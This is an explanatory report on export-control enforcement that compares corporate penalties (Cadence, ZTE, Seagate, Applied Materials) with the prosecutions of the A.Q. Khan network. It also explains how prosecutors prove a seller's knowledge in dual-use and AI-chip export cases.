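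Cadence (2026) confirms in a quarterly report that it paid the $140.6 million by the end of September 2025. Its revenue in the quarter before the payment was $1.28 billion, so the penalty equaled about ten days of revenue. The agreement also provided for three years' probation, with annual compliance reports to prosecutors. BIS ordered two internal audits. Prosecutors did not ask for an outside monitor.

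### ZTE, Seagate and Applied Materials

ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to send American goods to Iran without licences, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It paid $892 million to three agencies, and BIS suspended a further $300 million penalty. ZTE had also told the government it would dismiss four senior employees and discipline 35 others. A year later it admitted that it had dismissed the four but not disciplined the 35.

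BIS responded in April 2018 by activating a suspended seven-year denial order, which cut ZTE off from American parts and software. Within weeks the company had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened on its behalf, and BIS lifted the ban that July after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its board and senior managers. Losing American suppliers can hurt a company that depends on them far more than a fine.

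Seagate, an American hard drive maker, settled a purely civil case in April 2023. BIS alleged that the company committed 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021 by selling more than 7 million drives to the Chinese company Huawei, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023). BIS valued the drives at about $1.1 billion. The $300 million penalty was the largest BIS had ever imposed on its own, and it came with a suspended five-year denial order. Seagate admitted the conduct but said it had believed the sales were legal.

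Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, sold ion implanters to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) that in spring 2020 the company expected restrictions on customers such as SMIC and began planning to build the machines partly in Massachusetts, finish them in South Korea and ship them from there. On 25 September BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that "we need to go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

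Applied Materials had concluded that a machine "substantially transformed" in another country was no longer American. The research firm Kharon explains that this test comes from tariff law and isn't in the export rules. Moving production just as a restriction arrives looks like evasion, but a company that sincerely believes its new route is lawful is not acting wilfully. The company called the matter a misunderstanding and announced that the Justice Department had closed its investigation without action (Applied Materials, 2026).

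The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still bring a civil case. It charged Applied Materials with 56 violations, including two attempted violations, covering equipment worth $126 million. The penalty was twice that value, the most the statute allowed, according to the bureau's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Supply Chain Dive reported that the company could also lose its export privileges for three years if it breaks the settlement.

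### Penalties compared with sales

| Company | Type of case | Value of illicit exports | Penalty paid | Penalty divided by exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017) | Guilty plea and civil settlements | About $32 million | $892 million | 28 |
| Cadence (2025) | Guilty plea and civil settlement | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Civil settlement | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
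| Seagate (2023) | Civil settlement | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |

The two companies that pleaded guilty paid more per dollar of exports than the two that settled civil cases. Criminal cases may cost companies more, but four cases are too few to establish this, and ZTE's lies to investigators may also have raised its penalty.

The ratios are also less comparable than they look. ZTE's $32 million covers only the American goods in its Iranian business. ZTE forfeited $143 million, presumably because its contracts brought in much more than those goods cost, and using that figure instead lowers its ratio from 28 to about 6. Counting the later $1 billion as part of the penalty raises the original ratio to 59. Seagate's penalty was only about a quarter of its sales, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Record Penalty Imposed for Export Violation* reports that it was more than twice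 the estimated net profit on those sales.

Comparing the penalty with the profit from a violation is the better way to judge whether the violation made money, but settlements rarely disclose that profit. A ratio also can't show whether a penalty deters anyone, because deterrence also depends on how many violations the government never finds.

### Whether fines replace the punishment of managers

Critics of corporate settlements object that a fine falls on shareholders, most of whom knew nothing about the sales, while the managers who approved them keep their bonuses. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases.

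Cadence is a good example for the critics. Commissions from this one customer may have made up almost half of the account executive's pay in 2020. Cadence did not dismiss the executive until September 2024, more than three years after BIS subpoenaed the company. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) names only the company as a defendant, and no charges against an employee appear to be public. The conspiracy ended in April 2021, so the usual five-year limit for bringing charges has passed, unless prosecutors have a sealed case or a court has extended the deadline.

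Defenders of these settlements answer that the alternative is often no punishment at all. The Cadence sales staff with the most knowledge lived in China, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Some of the executives and finance staff had seen only fragments of what was happening, and a jury might not have found any one of them guilty of a wilful crime. The plea does not give immunity to any individual, and it requires Cadence to hand over evidence and to try to make its employees available as witnesses. Companies can also remove people whom prosecutors never charge. According to BIS, the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials.

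A case against a company does not have to replace one against its staff. Soong went to prison after his employer reported him, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors indicted three people and left the company uncharged. The critics' case is strongest when a company stays silent and the employees who know most are abroad. Prosecutors then depend on the company for evidence about individuals, and Cadence's settlement gave it little reason to provide more. Cadence lost part of its cooperation discount for failing to arrange the interviews in China, but a larger discount would probably not have reduced what it paid, because of how the agencies credited the two fines.

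## What happened to the members of the A.Q. Khan network?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-documented nuclear procurement network. Until 2003, he and his partners supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted six of the network's leading members. None of them went to prison after the verdict, although some had already spent years in custody. Their cases are relevant to chip smuggling because the prosecutors had to deal with suspects, witnesses and records in many countries.

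### How the network worked

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for nuclear power stations usually needs 3 to 5%, and bombs need far more. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride, a uranium gas, so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards. One machine raises the share very little, so engineers connect thousands of them in groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the pipes connect them.

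Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands. A Dutch contractor for Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, hired him in 1972 and had him translate secret documents on German centrifuges (Ricke 2012, *Der Aufstieg Pakistans zur Atommacht und der Beitrag deutscher Unternehmen*). He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and built an enrichment plant there, buying from the European suppliers he had come to know. Old friends such as the Dutch businessman Henk Slebos and the German engineer Heinz Mebus helped him. Later he sold the technology to other countries through a network that had about 50 key people, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*.

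Courts examined the Libyan order most closely. The Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012), the Swiss federal judgment on three of the suppliers, reconstructs it. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997. In 2000 it ordered 5,000 of a better model, and later doubled the order. Investigators in South Africa found plans for a plant with 5,832 machines. A Urenco expert thought the plant could produce enough material for nearly three warheads a month.

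Khan took the order and chose the suppliers. Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman working from Dubai, coordinated and paid them. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss specialist in vacuum valves, supplied valves and test equipment. His son Marco ran the family's companies. His other son, Urs, trained technicians in Dubai and Turkey and helped equip a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts.

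Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, had met Khan through selling pumps to Urenco's Dutch plant. He was responsible for the pipework that carries gas into and out of the centrifuges. Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges built this pipework in South Africa. Parts from the workshops went to Dubai, and from there by ship to Libya.

| Person | Role | Legal outcome | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Organiser | Confession and pardon in Pakistan, 2004; no trial | House arrest until 2009 |
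| B.S.A. Tahir | Coordinator and paymaster | No charges in Malaysia | About four years under a security law, ending in 2008 |
| Gerhard Wisser | South African workshop | Plea bargain, 2007: 18 years, suspended | Three years' correctional supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | South African workshop | Plea bargain, 2008: 13 years, suspended | No prison after the plea |
| Gotthard Lerch | Gas pipework | Plea bargain in Germany, 2008: five and a half years | 22 months before the verdict; the rest on probation |
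| Friedrich Tinner | Valves and contacts | Plea bargain in Switzerland, 2012: 24 months, suspended, and a fine | Five months before trial |
| Urs Tinner | Training and production | Plea bargain in Switzerland, 2012: 50 months | About 50 months before trial |
| Marco Tinner | Companies and paperwork | Plea bargain in Switzerland, 2012: 41 months | About 41 months before trial |

Age and illness explain part of this. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* (2008) reported that Geiges was 69 and seriously ill with cancer when he made his deal. Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail* reported that the Tinner brothers stayed free because their prison terms matched the time they had already spent in custody. The brothers and Tahir were detained longer than anyone else in the table, even though the brothers had helped the CIA break up the network and Tahir was never a defendant.

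### Evidence in other countries

Lerch's case depended heavily on help from other governments. German prosecutors sent fifteen requests for assistance, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia responded fully, according to Scoop's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008), a cable from the US consulate in Frankfurt. The United States and Britain were among those that answered in part or not at all. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because prosecutors believed much of the evidence was there.

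Even Malaysia, which did help, would not let Tahir travel to Germany (Time, 2011) and sent his written testimony instead. The German court could not use it, because defendants there have the right to question the witnesses against them. South Africa also refused to send two of Lerch's associates.

Swiss police arrested Lerch, and Switzerland extradited him on condition that Germany drop a charge of treason. This narrowed the case further, to violations of two export laws, as Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* explains. The stricter law carried up to fifteen years in prison for serious violations, but prosecutors could not show that Lerch had knowingly worked on a Libyan bomb.

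His first trial collapsed in 2006, and he pleaded guilty to illegal exports in October 2008. The judges took a year off his sentence because the proceedings had lasted almost four years. They also ordered him to pay 3.5 million euros, his estimated earnings from the scheme. Earlier that year, DW had reported an allegation that he had earned about 28 million.

Tahir's testimony was also a problem in Switzerland. Prosecutors there questioned him remotely, but the Federal Criminal Court found no record that anyone had formally placed him under a witness's duties, so his account did not count as witness testimony. The Urenco expert's report had the same defect. The two men had supplied much of the evidence that the centrifuges were for Libyan weapons.

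No court examined the whole network. German courts dealt with the pipework, South African courts with the workshop, and Swiss courts with valves, machine tools and training. Dividing the case this way made each defendant look less important. The presiding judge in Germany said that Lerch had not been a leading player. The Swiss judges reasoned that spreading nuclear weapons normally takes many people, so anyone without a leading role can have only a limited part in it. Khan, who led the network, was in Pakistan, where the government had pardoned him.

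### Why the Swiss judges accepted the Tinners' deal

The judges in the Tinner case wrote that the proposed sentences were too low. The maximum was fifteen years. For the acts the three men had admitted, the judges would have given each son about five years in prison and clearly more to Friedrich, who had brought his sons into the business.

The judges accepted the deal because a full trial could have ended in acquittals. The Swiss government had destroyed most of the seized files, and the time limits on some charges were running out. The judges held that they could cut a sentence by up to a quarter to secure a conviction otherwise in doubt.

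To fit Friedrich's deal within that limit, they counted his fine as if it were prison time. He received a suspended sentence of 24 months and a fine of 780 daily rates of 90 francs, or 70,200 francs. At one day in prison per daily rate, the fine counted as 26 months, which brought his total to 50 months, the same as Urs's, though he served only five.

The judges gave the family no credit for working with the CIA, which had paid them at least $1 million. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, report that the judges thought the family had cooperated mainly for money and out of fear of what would happen if they refused.

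The court confiscated little of the network's money. Tahir had paid 22.5 million francs into accounts belonging to the Tinners and their companies, and at least 9 million of that went to suppliers. The judges confiscated about 14,500 francs that they linked to these payments, taken from a bank account and the sale of Urs's car, and about 170,000 francs of the CIA's money. They let the prosecution waive its claim to the rest, partly because nobody could trace it.

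Swiss prosecutors also pursued a subcontractor, an engineer they accused of designing electronic controls for a cascade of 64 centrifuges on Marco Tinner's orders (Bundesstrafgericht, *Urteil vom 12. November 2014*, 2014). They asked for a suspended penalty of 30,000 francs, a fine of 6,000 and repayment of the 30,000 he had received.

According to the published summary of the Bundesstrafgericht's *TPF 2014 123* (2014), helping someone to make nuclear weapons is punishable only if that person is committing a punishable offence. The alleged work, however, began on 19 June 2003, a day after the Tinners' contract with a CIA front company, and the charges against the Tinners stopped at that contract.

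### Weak laws, and what Germany changed

Some members of the network had broken no law under which they could be prosecuted. According to Time, Malaysia's export controls were so weak that much of what Tahir did there was legal, and the authorities cleared him when they released him. Peter Griffin, a British trader, had sold equipment with the approval of UK customs and denied knowing that it was for enrichment. Albright and Rietz add that managers at the Malaysian factory, several Libyans and many subcontractors never faced prosecution. In 2004, the UN Security Council responded to the scandal by requiring all states to criminalise such trafficking.

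West Germany had been just as lax when Khan was buying for Pakistan. Ricke's account, based on court judgments, begins with Albrecht Migule, a businessman from Freiburg. In 1976 and 1977 Migule agreed to sell Pakistan a complete factory for making uranium hexafluoride for about 15 million marks. He sent it in 62 shipments, described as equipment for a chemical plant, and the customs authorities even provided him with a warehouse. He knew he needed export licences but never applied for them.

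The US government named the firm to the West Germans in June 1980, and Britain did the same in July. The economics ministry saw no reason to look into it until October, and the regional finance office then opened only an administrative case. The office told prosecutors after the press reported the story in 1981. In March 1985 a judge gave Migule a suspended sentence of eight months and ordered him to pay 30,000 marks, about 0.2% of the contract price. The maximum prison term at the time was three years. Prosecutors brought no charges against Mebus, who had managed the project.

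Lerch's first prosecution went even worse. He and a colleague at a pump maker had allegedly ordered enrichment equipment from a Swiss company and sent it through France to Pakistan. Switzerland refused legal assistance on the export offence, so German prosecutors could charge the two only with taking confidential documents. A court in Cologne acquitted them in 1992. Lerch was working on Libya's order by 1999.

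Germany tightened its export controls after several scandals, above all the news that a German businessman had built a poison gas factory at Rabta in Libya. The government began to require licences for unlisted goods if they were meant for weapons, gave the customs and licensing offices more staff, and in 1992 allowed customs investigators to tap telephones. The maximum sentence rose to five years for ordinary violations and fifteen for especially serious ones.

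Prison terms became longer too. In 1990 Rudolf Ortmayer received five years for exports to Pakistan that included tritium, a gas that makes nuclear bombs more powerful. His group had obtained a licence to send the gas to Hong Kong, then sent empty containers there and the full ones to Karachi. Ernest Piffl received three and a half years in 1998 for exporting thousands of unfinished centrifuge parts, according to exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*. In 2005 a Munich court gave a businessman called Rainer V. the heaviest sentence, seven years and three months, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. His pumps and other equipment were worth about 400,000 euros, roughly a twentieth of the price of Migule's factory without adjusting for inflation.

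These cases were unusual. A German defence lawyer recalled on exportcontrols.info that most of the criminal proceedings over weapons technology ended in dismissal and that few led to a noticeable prison term.

Rainer V.'s deal was much smaller than Lerch's, but he received a longer sentence than Lerch did three years later. Rainer V. had shipped from Munich and lied to German officials, so German investigators could build the case themselves. Lerch's shorter sentence was probably due more to gaps in the evidence from abroad than to any weakness in German law at the time.

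### What stopped the network

The sales to Libya ended before any of the verdicts in the table, so prosecutors did not stop them. The CIA had recruited the Tinners by June 2003. On 3 October, the authorities intercepted the German freighter *BBC China*, which was carrying falsely labelled parts for as many as 2,208 centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. They seized most of the cargo in an Italian port, but some reached Libya. On 19 December, Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme, and it later opened its records to international inspectors.

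The Swiss Federal Criminal Court attributed Libya's decision to the seizure, but the seizure was probably not the only cause, since Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. Intelligence work and diplomacy had stopped Libya from being a customer ten months before Swiss prosecutors opened their investigation. In Pakistan, the government ended Khan's business by confining him to his home.

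Criminal investigators did secure the remaining equipment and plans. In September 2004, South African authorities seized eleven containers of gas-handling equipment, packed and ready to ship, along with the plans for the plant. Libya no longer wanted them, but another buyer might have. The later cases also led people who had denied their involvement for years to admit it.

Opinions differ on whether the punishments deterred anyone. Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the Swiss prosecutors, saw the Tinner case as a strong warning. A year earlier, Time had called the mild punishments a missed opportunity. The Tinner brothers' years in custody were a real penalty, but a future organiser would probably look at what happened to Khan.

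### How far the comparison with chips holds

AI chip smugglers use many of the same methods as the Khan network. Ortmayer shipped nuclear-grade metal as stainless steel, and Operation Gatekeeper's defendants allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips. Both kinds of network use front companies and third countries, and both have involved Malaysia. The buyer usually stays in a country that will not extradite him. A prosecutor in a chip case can therefore expect the problems that weakened the case against Lerch, especially if the witnesses live in several countries.

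The goods are very different, however. The Urenco expert could tell that the Libyan plant's only purpose was to make bomb material, and only a few organisations had a legitimate reason to buy centrifuge equipment. Nvidia's chips are standard products that cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses buy in huge numbers. They are also resold, so a smuggler can buy from a dealer who doesn't know where they are going. An order for a few hundred chips looks like normal trade, so it is less likely to alert a supplier or an intelligence agency than an unusual order for centrifuge parts.

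Unlike centrifuge parts, chips are also useful as soon as they arrive. Libya received large quantities of centrifuge parts from December 2002 but had no rotors for the better centrifuges and could not assemble them, so stopping one component held up the whole project. In the Tampa case, investigators stopped two shipments, but the 400 chips in the earlier shipments would have worked without the chips that were stopped.

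Khan's network also depended on a few specialists with decades of experience, such as Friedrich Tinner and Lerch, and it spent six years on Libya's order without delivering a working plant. Those years gave intelligence agencies time to find and recruit its members. Hao Global, the Texas exporter, handled thousands of chips within months, and its owner needed no hard-to-replace engineering knowledge. Arresting one broker is therefore likely to damage a chip network less than losing the Tinners damaged Khan's.

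Enforcers have an advantage with AI chips that they lacked with centrifuges, because nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of companies, which can record serial numbers and ask who the customer is. Khan could spread his orders for centrifuge parts among small workshops in several countries, but no workshop can make an advanced AI chip.

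## How do prosecutors prove that a seller knew?

A seller can lawfully send an AI server to a university in Ohio or unlawfully send the same server to a company in Shanghai, so the server itself doesn't show whether the sale was a crime. In a drugs case, the prosecutor can show the jury something illegal, but dual-use goods are legal to own and are often on another continent by the time of the trial. The case therefore depends on where the goods were going and what the seller believed about their destination.

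### From purpose to strict liability

Laws differ in what the accused must have known or intended. In an invented example, a broker sells 2,000 AI servers to a two-month-old company in a country where the sale would normally need no licence. The company has no data centre. It asks him to remove the labels before shipping, and he does. The company turns out to have a Chinese parent, so the export needed a licence, which he didn't have. The table starts with the standard hardest to prove.

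| Standard | What the prosecution must prove | Evidence that would meet it in the broker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wanted the forbidden result | A message saying he wants a Chinese developer to have the servers |
| Wilfulness | He knew that his conduct was unlawful | A message saying the sale is illegal |
| Actual knowledge | He knew the relevant fact | An email telling him who the parent company is |
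| Wilful blindness | He believed the fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it | Proof that he suspected a Chinese parent and cancelled the ownership check |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregarded a serious risk | Proof that he noticed the warning signs and shipped anyway |
| Negligence | A reasonable seller would have realised | The warning signs themselves, even if he missed them |
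| Strict liability | He did the forbidden act | The unlicensed shipment |

Prosecutors seldom need to prove purpose in export cases. It would be hard to prove, because most smugglers want the money and don't care what the buyer does. In Linwei Ding's espionage case, prosecutors had to prove something close to purpose, and the judge threw out the convictions.

The main American export crimes require wilfulness, and the leading case on wilfulness concerns firearms. Sillasse Bryan had no licence to deal in them. According to LexPlug's *Bryan v. United States*, he used straw purchasers to buy pistols in Ohio, assured them that he would file off the serial numbers, and resold the guns in Brooklyn. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bryan v. United States* (1998) held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew about the licensing rule. The Ninth Circuit's *Firearms—Dealing, Importing, or Manufacturing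 Without License* (2020) sets out the test: the defendant must have known that his conduct was unlawful, but not which rule it broke.

The hypothetical broker could therefore be guilty without ever having read the export regulations. Removing the labels is evidence against him, as the serial numbers were against Bryan, but it is weaker evidence. A reseller might remove labels to put its own brand on the machines, while it is hard to think of an honest reason for filing the number off a pistol.

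Wilfulness concerns the broker's knowledge of the law, but he must also have known the facts. If he knew that unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies were illegal but sincerely thought this buyer was independent, he committed no crime. That gives a dishonest seller a reason not to find out, so courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court set two requirements for wilful blindness: the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and he must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. It was a civil patent case, in which a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that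 requires knowledge.

Failing to ask is not enough under that test. If the broker noticed something odd about the buyer and shipped without asking, he was reckless. Recklessness is not enough for a wilful export crime, although a proposed US ban on superintelligence includes it. If he never noticed anything odd, he was at most negligent. BIS could still fine him up to twice the value of the order. If the servers cost $250,000 each, the order is worth $500 million and the maximum fine is $1 billion.

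### What the export regulations mean by knowledge

Many export rules apply only if the exporter "knows" a particular fact, and the regulations define the word broadly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, a person who is aware that a fact is highly probable knows it, and the bureau infers that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided the facts. This wording has been in the regulations since 1996, and American foreign bribery law has used the same idea since 1988, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

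The regulations differ from *Global-Tech* in a small way that can decide a case. *Global-Tech*, a patent case, made avoiding the facts a separate requirement, whereas under the regulations it is only one of the ways the agency can show awareness. A broker who thought the buyer very likely had a Chinese parent company, and shipped without avoiding any facts, therefore has "knowledge" in a civil case. To send him to prison, prosecutors must still prove wilfulness.

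The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once tried to widen the definition further. Its *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) would have treated an exporter as knowing anything that a reasonable person in his position would have thought more likely than not, a standard close to negligence. A broker who saw a 60% chance that a buyer had a Chinese parent company would have met the new test but perhaps not the old one. BIS argued that companies already treated the two tests alike, and it left criminal liability out of the change. It withdrew the proposal in October 2006, citing public comments and its own review of the existing rules.

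### Catch-all controls

Export lists describe goods, so they work poorly when a suspect buyer orders ordinary ones. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, describes how a Dutch company called VDT sold Pakistan 6,200 steel tubes between 1976 and 1979. Its managers were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges. A court acquitted the company in 1984 because prosecutors could not prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges. The managers' knowledge did not matter because the offence depended on the tubes' design.

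A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for a forbidden use. The nuclear catch-all in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Title 15* applies to any item under US export rules, except those going to certain countries, if the exporter knows it will contribute directly or indirectly to particular nuclear activities. This covers the seller of ordinary tubes, but it makes knowledge part of the violation even in a civil case. It also gives the two sides more to dispute. In the German Vanaki case, courts disagreed about whether the evidence pointed to an Iranian weapons programme at all.

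Since May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied the same idea to AI. Under its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), sellers may need a licence if they know that a cloud company will use their chips to train a model for a customer headquartered in China, and that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance also covers Americans who only provide services. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats training for a Chinese customer as a warning sign, after which the exporter must consider whether the model will have a military use.

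The second step is much harder to prove. The same general-purpose model can draft advertisements and analyse satellite pictures, and when the chips arrive, even its developer may not know who will use it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 avoids part of this problem because it requires a licence for some of these sales even without proof of military use.

### The Slebos case

Henk Slebos studied metallurgy with A.Q. Khan at Delft in the 1960s and began supplying Khan's laboratory in Pakistan in the late 1970s. In 1980 the director of the Dutch economic investigation service warned him about three suspicious transactions and told him that some goods needed a licence. Slebos later testified that he carried on because he was short of money, and that he knew he risked a fine.

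In October 1983, customs officers at Schiphol airport found an American oscilloscope that Slebos was exporting without a licence. Oscilloscopes display fast electrical signals and are useful in both ordinary electronics and nuclear tests. A Pakistani general had ordered it and suggested sending the main unit through a company in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. Slebos told the freight company that the shipment was "difficult". He sent four boxes of related parts straight to Pakistan through another shipper to reduce the chance that anyone would notice.

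While awaiting trial, Slebos applied for a licence for the same oscilloscope, and sued when the ministry refused. He lost *Slebos Research BV v. Minister for Economic Affairs* (1985) after the government produced evidence that Pakistan could use the instrument for nuclear purposes. In the criminal case, a court sentenced him to a year in prison that July. He had told the judges that he had regularly supplied "the Khan project", which he described as a laboratory for enriching reactor fuel.

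A year later, the appeal court disagreed about the punishment. It found that he had intentionally tried to export the oscilloscope without a licence, despite the earlier warning, but that prosecutors had not proved that Pakistan would use it in its nuclear programme. It also took account of his clean record, and gave him a suspended sentence of six months and a fine of 20,000 guilders, about 9,000 euros. Pakistan's possible uses for the instrument had decided the licensing case, but the criminal court required proof of the actual intended use, which his confession did not provide even though he was a regular supplier.

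Slebos was guilty only because the oscilloscope was on the list of controlled goods. From 1996, Dutch officials could also order an exporter to get a licence for a particular shipment of unlisted goods. They had issued 22 of these orders by 2004, and Slijper estimates that about two-thirds concerned Slebos. Such an order makes prosecution easier, because the prosecutor can prove that the exporter received it and shipped without a licence, and doesn't have to prove what the foreign buyer planned.

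The second prosecution used both kinds of control. It concerned goods, including graphite, pressure gauges and rubber sealing rings, that went to a purchasing organisation for Khan's laboratory between 1999 and 2002. By then Slebos admitted having helped Pakistan to build a bomb, according to *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005), but prosecutors only had to prove that the licences were missing. The court in Alkmaar sentenced him in December 2005 to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009) reported a heavier sentence on appeal of 18 months, with six suspended, and fines of 135,000 euros.

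### What persuades courts

People rarely write down that they are breaking the law, so courts infer knowledge from smaller facts. The Rechtbank Alkmaar (2005) did this in detail when it convicted one of Slebos's employees, an engineer who ordered the goods and arranged their transport, over three shipments. He denied having known that six pressure gauges needed a licence. But the company had made about twenty licence applications for Pakistan in 1997 and dropped them all when officials asked for more information, and the judges thought he must have known about them. The supplier had also warned in writing that export controls applied to the gauges.

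He answered that the bookkeeper had filed those letters and that he had probably read them only after the gauges left. The judges replied that he should have checked, and that he had at least knowingly accepted a considerable chance that the export was illegal. Dutch law counts accepting such a chance as intent, but it is closer to recklessness than to American wilfulness, so an American prosecutor with the same papers would have had more to prove.

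His explanation for the sealing rings was weaker. He said that after the ministry stopped 11,000 of them in August 2001, his employer told him to throw them away, so they belonged to nobody and he took them abroad as a private person. Investigators found an order list on which he had written "DELIVERED" and "BELGRADO" next to the rings. Stamps in his passport matched a drive through Hungary to Serbia, where his brother ran a company that could send goods on to Pakistan. The court gave him 180 hours of community service, a three-month suspended sentence and a 5,000-euro fine.

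The same court acquitted him over a batch of bearings because they had needed no licence, regardless of what he knew. The ministry had issued an order requiring one, but sent it by ordinary post with the wrong address. The judges found it unlikely that the order had arrived, so it had never taken effect.

Earlier warnings are powerful evidence because a seller who received one can hardly claim ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends American companies letters about suspicious customers. These letters help honest firms and create a record against the others. A general notice can have a similar effect. In May 2025, BIS announced a high probability that the makers of certain Chinese AI chips had needed an American licence. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) points out that data centres using those chips could now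 face a case based on their awareness of that probability.

Code names and false papers show that someone was hiding something. Cadence's sales staff used an invented English name for a blacklisted university, and Slebos reportedly called his Pakistani business "Project Butter Factory". In 1999 one of his suppliers described a shipment of graphite as electronic assemblies for computers. Deceiving export inspectors is harder to explain away than other concealment, which a defendant can always say was meant to fool a competitor or the tax office. This is why the alleged label-swapping in the Super Micro case is so damaging.

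A high price is weaker evidence that the seller knew. A buyer who pays far above the market rate may be paying for the seller's silence, but AI chips are often scarce, so honest buyers pay extra too. Prosecutors don't always need to prove a payment. Euronews' *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML* (2025) reported that a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian man to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia but acquitted him of taking money for it.

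Insiders can testify to what the documents leave out, such as a conversation in a car or what everyone in the office understood a nickname to mean. This is why the guilty pleas of Ting-Wei Sun and Alan Hao Hsu matter to the cases against others. A jury will hear that such a witness hopes for a shorter sentence, so prosecutors look for messages that confirm his story.

What the seller knew can also affect the seriousness of the charge and the sentence. Slijper reports that a British court convicted Abu Siddiqui in 2001 of illegal exports to Khan but suspended his sentence because the judge believed Siddiqui did not know that Khan ran the nuclear programme. In 2005 a Dutch court gave Frans van Anraat, who had sold Iraq chemicals for poison gas, the maximum sentence available but acquitted him of genocide. Dawn reported that prosecutors could not prove he knew exactly how Iraq would use the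 chemicals.

### Red flags and the case for a lower standard

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes lists of "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is one, the exporter must make enquiries, and an exporter who ships without a good explanation risks being found to have had "knowledge". BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", as they would by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the destination.

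The May 2025 guidance added eleven red flags for AI chips, and the invented broker's customer raises several. Nobody knows where it will install the servers, and it can't show that it has the power or cooling to run them. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can draw about ten kilowatts, so 2,000 servers need about 20 megawatts. BIS advises suppliers to look more closely at any data centre above 10 megawatts. Neither list mentions a request to remove labels, but BIS presents both as incomplete.

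Red flags make it easier to prove that the broker noticed, since he can hardly call a customer normal when it matches a published description of a smuggler. The criminal standard stays the same, though some would lower it to cover recklessness or negligence. A seller in a long chain of dealers can stay ignorant without trying, and checking a buyer costs little compared with a $500 million order.

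The main objection to lower standards is that prison is too harsh for someone who was only careless. Lower standards also give firms a reason to refuse lawful customers, because a lost sale costs less than a trial. Several of the AI red flags describe ordinary start-ups, which are often new, have little online presence and never bought advanced chips before October 2022. Ownership checks also burden small dealers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace the ultimate owners of their customers wherever those customers operate.

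A Dutch case shows how refusal works in practice. In 1986 officials told Slebos that he was free to export 10,000 small steel balls without a licence, but that they could still discourage suppliers from dealing with him. Companies such as Philips had already become reluctant to sell to him. His lawyer compared the treatment to a *Berufsverbot*, German for a ban on practising one's occupation. An honest trader could lose his suppliers in the same way, without a judge reviewing the evidence.

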